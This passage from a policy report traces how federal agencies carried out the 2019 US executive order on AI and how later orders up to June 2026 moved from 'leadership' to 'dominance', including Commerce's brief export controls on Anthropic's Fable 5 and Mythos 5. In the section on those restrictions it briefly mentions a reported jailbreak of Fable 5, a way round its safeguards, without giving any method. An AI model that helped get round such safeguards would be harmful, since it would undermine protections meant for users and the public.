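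Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked in late 2022, and their Stanford white paper came out on December 20. There was no official list of the agencies covered, so they compiled their own list of 41: the cabinet-level departments and agencies, the 19 bodies that federal law classes as independent regulatory agencies, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). For each one, they tried the web address OMB had prescribed, a general web search, a search of the agency's own site, and the government's AI.gov library.

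The 2022 audit found five plans, from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and USAID. The other 36 agencies had published none. They included the Department of Transportation, which has obvious reasons to think about AI because it regulates aircraft and car safety.

Not every published plan was useful. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section, while the health department identified 11 statutes that directly or indirectly allowed it to regulate AI, more than 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. Lawrence and colleagues credit the health department's earlier work on an AI strategy for this detail. That work included plans by the Food and Drug Administration for AI in medical devices.

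Different readings of the form may explain part of the difference. In its template, OMB asked for statutes authorizing regulations specifically on AI. Few existed in 2021, so "None" could have been a defensible answer, while the health department also counted laws that apply to AI indirectly. Different readings do not explain the other blank sections, though. A department that had asked companies about barriers to AI would probably have had something to report.

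### How much of the order agencies carried out

The Agency AI Plans were one part of a wider audit. Lawrence and colleagues went through the order line by line and identified 23 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence on each.

| Status in November 2022 | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 9 | 39% |
| Could not be determined | 13 | 57% |
| Not implemented | 1 | 4% |

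Work that agencies finished late still counted as implemented. The nine implemented items therefore include OMB's memorandum and the Select Committee's report on cloud computing, both finished more than a year late.

These figures are safer to use than the combined totals in the 2023 version of the study, which also covers a second executive order and a law. The 2023 text lists 11 of 45 requirements as implemented, 7 as unfulfilled and 26 as unknown, which adds up to only 44. The headings in its summary table also appear to be swapped. As printed, the table shows that agencies carried out 4 percent of the order and failed to carry out 39 percent.

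The 13 unknowns are the most telling result. Outsiders can find little evidence of whether an agency "considered" something or reported in private, so agencies may have met all 13 requirements or none. Across the two orders, requirements with a deadline and a specific product had a better record, perhaps because officials knew what they had to produce, but also because researchers can verify a published document more easily than a change in priorities.

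The audit has other limits, most of which Lawrence and colleagues discuss. They relied only on public evidence. They gave every requirement equal weight, so a notice asking for comments on data counted as much as the memorandum to all regulators. They also had to guess which agencies owed a plan, so the figure of 5 out of 41 is an estimate. The compliance rate would still have been poor, at up to 33 percent, if the White House had meant to cover only 15 agencies.

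The 2022 audit attributes the results mainly to vague instructions and a lack of expertise, staff and senior leadership, but does not rule out other causes. Agencies may have put less effort into a policy that they expected the next president to drop. This seems especially plausible for plans that the president's budget office requested in the last weeks of one administration and was due to receive under the next.

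### The list that the White House would not provide

GAO reviewed some of the same duties a year later with better access, since it could question officials and see unpublished agency documents. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies and credited the Commerce Department with completing the standards plan. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Those requirements also included inventories of the agencies' own AI systems, which came from a different order, so the results don't measure compliance with the 2019 order alone.

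GAO also confirmed that the missing list was an obstacle. OSTP had never told agencies which of them had to follow M-21-06, so an agency without a plan could say it had not been told to write one. GAO recommended that OSTP send agencies a list, but OSTP disagreed. By July 2024, GAO had heard of no progress.

GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior, to review their powers and send OMB a plan. Those three agreed and gave target dates in December 2024, three and a half years after the original deadline.

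Agencies complied more often with Biden's instructions on their own use of AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of large agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI, as a 2024 OMB memorandum required. It compared this with the 12 percent of an earlier group of agencies that had published Agency AI Plans. The earlier group included many small independent regulators. None of the 19 independent regulators had published a plan, but excluding them raises the earlier rate only to 23 percent (5 of 22). A lack of capacity is unlikely to fully explain the low earlier rate, because 12 of the 15 cabinet departments had published no Agency AI Plan by late 2022, yet all 15 posted a compliance plan in 2024.

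In September 2024, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* likewise reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements that GAO selected from Biden's 2023 order on AI. These requirements covered tasks inside government, which are easier than reviewing powers over whole industries. The tasks also fell to central bodies such as OMB and the Office of Personnel Management, not to the departments that had failed to publish Agency AI Plans. Stanford HAI credits the White House and the agencies with paying much more attention to the later instructions. AI was also a far more prominent issue after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 than when the Agency AI Plans fell due.

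## How later policy used the language of leadership, 2020 to 2026

Agencies left parts of the order undone, but it appears to be still in force. Trump gave it no end date, and his first AI order after returning to office, in January 2025, named only Biden's order as revoked. Biden seems not to have revoked the 2019 order either, since three departments were still promising in December 2024 to deliver the regulatory plans it called for. A later order on another subject could have revoked it, but that would be unusual. Research agencies would therefore still be formally required to send the White House yearly estimates of their AI spending.

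### What Congress put into law

Congress created a similar program by statute at the start of 2021. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), requires the president to run an initiative of that name. Its first purpose is to "ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research and development, and its second is to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI. A president cannot revoke a statute, so this initiative is harder to end than the 2019 initiative. It ends ten years after January 1, 2021, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9411*, a reprint of the law.

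The Act was part of a large defense bill that Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, according to LexBlog. Later that month the White House nevertheless welcomed the Act, saying it had "codified into law and expanded" many existing AI policies.

That claim has some basis. The Act requires an interagency committee, regular strategic plans and a coordinated budget for AI research, all of which resemble arrangements in the order or in place just before it. But the White House had an obvious interest in taking credit, and LexBlog traces the provisions to earlier bills in Congress. Senators introduced the first of these in May 2019, three months after the order. They could have borrowed from it, but they could easily have concluded without it that federal AI research needed coordination.

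Congress wrote only part of the order into law. The Act contains no equivalent of the Agency AI Plans or of the plan to protect the American advantage. If a president revoked the order, it would no longer require those plans, but research coordination would continue under the Act until 2031.

Biden in 2023 and Trump in January 2025 also used the Act's definition of AI, not the circular one in the 2019 order. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

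### Biden: leading through safeguards

Biden kept the idea of leadership but broadened it beyond technical advances. In his October order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), he wrote that the speed of progress in AI "compels the United States to lead". Leadership also meant "pioneering those systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly" and promoting them abroad. He planned to seek common safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

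The text still contained some economic rivalry. Biden wanted to attract foreign AI experts and keep them, so that future companies and technologies would be American. His national security memorandum of October 2024, whose title begins "Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", combined the two ideas. Its first objective was to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

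### Trump's second term: from leadership to dominance

The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed three days after he returned to office, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". This was a more ambitious aim than that of his 2019 order, which sought to sustain and enhance a "leadership position".

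The new term "dominance" suggests a large margin over every other country, including allies. "Leadership" is looser, since several countries can lead in different parts of a field and a leader can want the others to do well. But Trump did not define "dominance", and elsewhere in the order he used "leadership" as if it meant the same thing. He also left out civil liberties and privacy, which he had promised to protect in 2019, and asked instead for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

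That order led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race" (Crossan and Franco, 2025, *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*). The plan's reasoning is that the country with the largest AI industry and user base will set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily. Unlike the 2019 order, it names China, and it directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

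The language of a race reappeared in November 2025 in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order that told the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science. Trump compared the effort with the Manhattan Project. The full text, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, is less dramatic. It gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them, if it had the money. Much of this resembles the 2019 instructions on opening federal data and computing to researchers. Success is harder to judge than it was for the Manhattan Project, which had a single product, the atomic bomb, because the energy secretary revises the Genesis list every year.

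In December 2025 Trump used the AI race to justify action against American states. He wrote in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that excessive state regulation made it harder to win. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for some broadband money, as far as the law allowed. OMB's 2020 memorandum had only suggested that agencies might use their existing powers against such laws. Trump also asked for a national framework that protected children and copyright, and he told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws.

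In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) made security part of the stated policy. The phrase "global AI dominance" still appears there, in a sentence about cybersecurity.

| Document | Stated aim | Whom the country must lead | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | "Sustain and enhance" a "leadership position" | "Strategic competitors and adversarial nations" | Technology, security, civil liberties, privacy |
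| 2020 Act | "Ensure continued United States leadership" in research | The world, with no rival named | Intelligence sources and methods |
| October 2023 order | "Advance and govern" AI under eight principles | The world, partly by sharing safeguards | Safety, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy |
| January 2025 order | "Sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | The world, with no rival named | AI from "ideological bias" |
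| December 2025 order | "Sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance" | "Adversaries" | Companies from state rules; children; copyright |
| June 2026 order | "Promote AI innovation and security" | The world, and "adversaries" in particular | Computer systems, intellectual property |

### Did the 2019 order set the vocabulary?

The repeated verbs are the best evidence that the 2019 order influenced later policy. "Sustain and enhance" appears in the policy sentence of three of Trump's AI orders across two terms, probably because someone copied it. The one direct citation is in Trump's December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, which describes agencies' work as in line with the 2019 order.

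Citations of the 2019 order stopped after that. Trump did not mention it in any of the four orders from 2025 and 2026 described above. In December 2025 he cited the January 2025 order as the start of his policy. The White House's fact sheet for the June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists his achievements on AI from his return to office onward and leaves out the American AI Initiative. The initiative would have been easy to include as an achievement, so its omission suggests that the White House no longer saw it as the foundation of its AI policy.

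The idea of leadership was also older than the order. Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 listed AI among the technologies the country would prioritize to keep its competitive advantage. In August 2018 Congress created a commission to study, among other things, how the United States could maintain a technological advantage in AI. China's 2017 plan gave officials in both parties a reason to talk about leadership, independent of the 2019 order.

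The 2019 order does not contain "race" or "dominance", the most striking words in the later orders. The second Trump administration favored the word "dominance" on many subjects. Ballotpedia's list of its orders includes "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", and Trump promised "energy dominance" in the Genesis order. One phrase in the later orders probably came from the 2019 order, but the more aggressive language seems to have come from elsewhere.

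### Arguments over the framing

Most regulators did not publish their Agency AI Plans, despite the initiative's leadership framing. The initiative's record is therefore poor support for the argument, made by supporters of this framing, that it gives dozens of agencies a common aim that both parties accept.

The security argument is stronger, because the first country to build a model that finds serious software flaws can repair its own systems before an enemy attacks them. Trump's June 2026 order follows this logic by setting up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute fixes. But this lead helps only if defenders act quickly, and it ends early if a rival steals or copies the model.

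Leadership in AI may also bring influence over global rules. Trump made this case in 2019, when he tied leadership to "shaping the global evolution of AI" in line with American values. Market share helps, because foreign companies that build on American products adopt some of their design choices. But formal standards depend on consensus, so the United States needs other countries to agree, however good its models are.

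Critics worry most about safety. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that the rhetoric of a race, as well as a real one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Trump's claim in December 2025 that companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win is close to what they feared. A defender could fairly reply that unsafe products also lose races, and that the same administration forced a leading model off the market six months later. A race still puts pressure on testing because testing takes time, and developers who think they are behind will be the most tempted to skip it.

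The effect of this language on cooperation depends on the partner. Trump told officials in the Genesis order to look for international scientific collaboration, and the 2020 Act provides for work with strategic allies. Cooperation with rivals is harder, and a safety agreement without China would not cover some of the most capable developers. A government that says it is racing for supremacy gives its rivals reason to distrust any proposal to slow down. Rivals might bargain more seriously with a country that was clearly ahead. A lead could then help secure an agreement, but Trump did not mention seeking one in any of the orders compared here.

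None of these documents defines winning. One country could have the best model while another had more users, cheaper chips or more factory robots. In 2019 Trump declared that the United States already led, so the goal was to keep that lead, with no end date. The lack of an end point is a minor problem for "leadership", since a company can reasonably aim to keep the largest market share indefinitely. It is more serious for a "race", because the word implies that a period of unusual risk and sacrifice will end.

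### The June 2026 restrictions: promoting against protecting

The 2019 order directed agencies to promote American AI and to protect it, but gave no rule for cases where they could not do both. One such case arose in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model highly capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House prepared an order in response, then abruptly postponed it in late May after inviting AI executives to the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

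Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. Trump wrote that nothing in this section authorized a mandatory license for new models.

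Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two of them. It told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it saw no other way to comply immediately.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration the company had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's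 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's response to the problem and said the episode had damaged trust. The department's letter gave no details of the threat, so outsiders had little basis for judging either account.

The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on a power to inform a single company, in confidence, that it needs a license to export something. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted access for people from every country. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's code or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The best argument for Commerce is probably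 that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of such answers. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because the same rules exempt finished software from the ban on release to foreigners within the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. The public had been without access for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), although some approved organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 a week earlier. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems itself, report malicious use to officials and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

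Protecting the technology directly hindered efforts to promote it. Trump had signed an order in July 2025 on exporting American AI, and foreign customers now had reason to wonder whether Washington might switch off what they bought. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs. If Fable really had made serious attacks easier, 18 days offline would have been a small loss by comparison. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official could have used the same words to defend keeping the models offline, so the goal of leadership was no help in deciding whether to restore them.

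OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a milder form of the same policy. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it held back the wider launch until officials approved it in July. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies could not treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the program an involuntary system of preapproval.

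Conner also saw a stark contradiction with Trump's promise not to require licenses. Strictly, the promise covers only one section of the June order and does not limit the Commerce Department's export powers. But Anthropic did face a license requirement for a time. Whether OpenAI faced one in practice depends on what would have happened if it had refused, which nobody outside the government knows. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the June order as less of a change than many commentators did, because the administration already preferred to govern through broad executive discretion.

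The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for information about it. The framework was still secret in October. Outsiders could not determine which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether a participating developer may still share its models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare (Conner, 2026).
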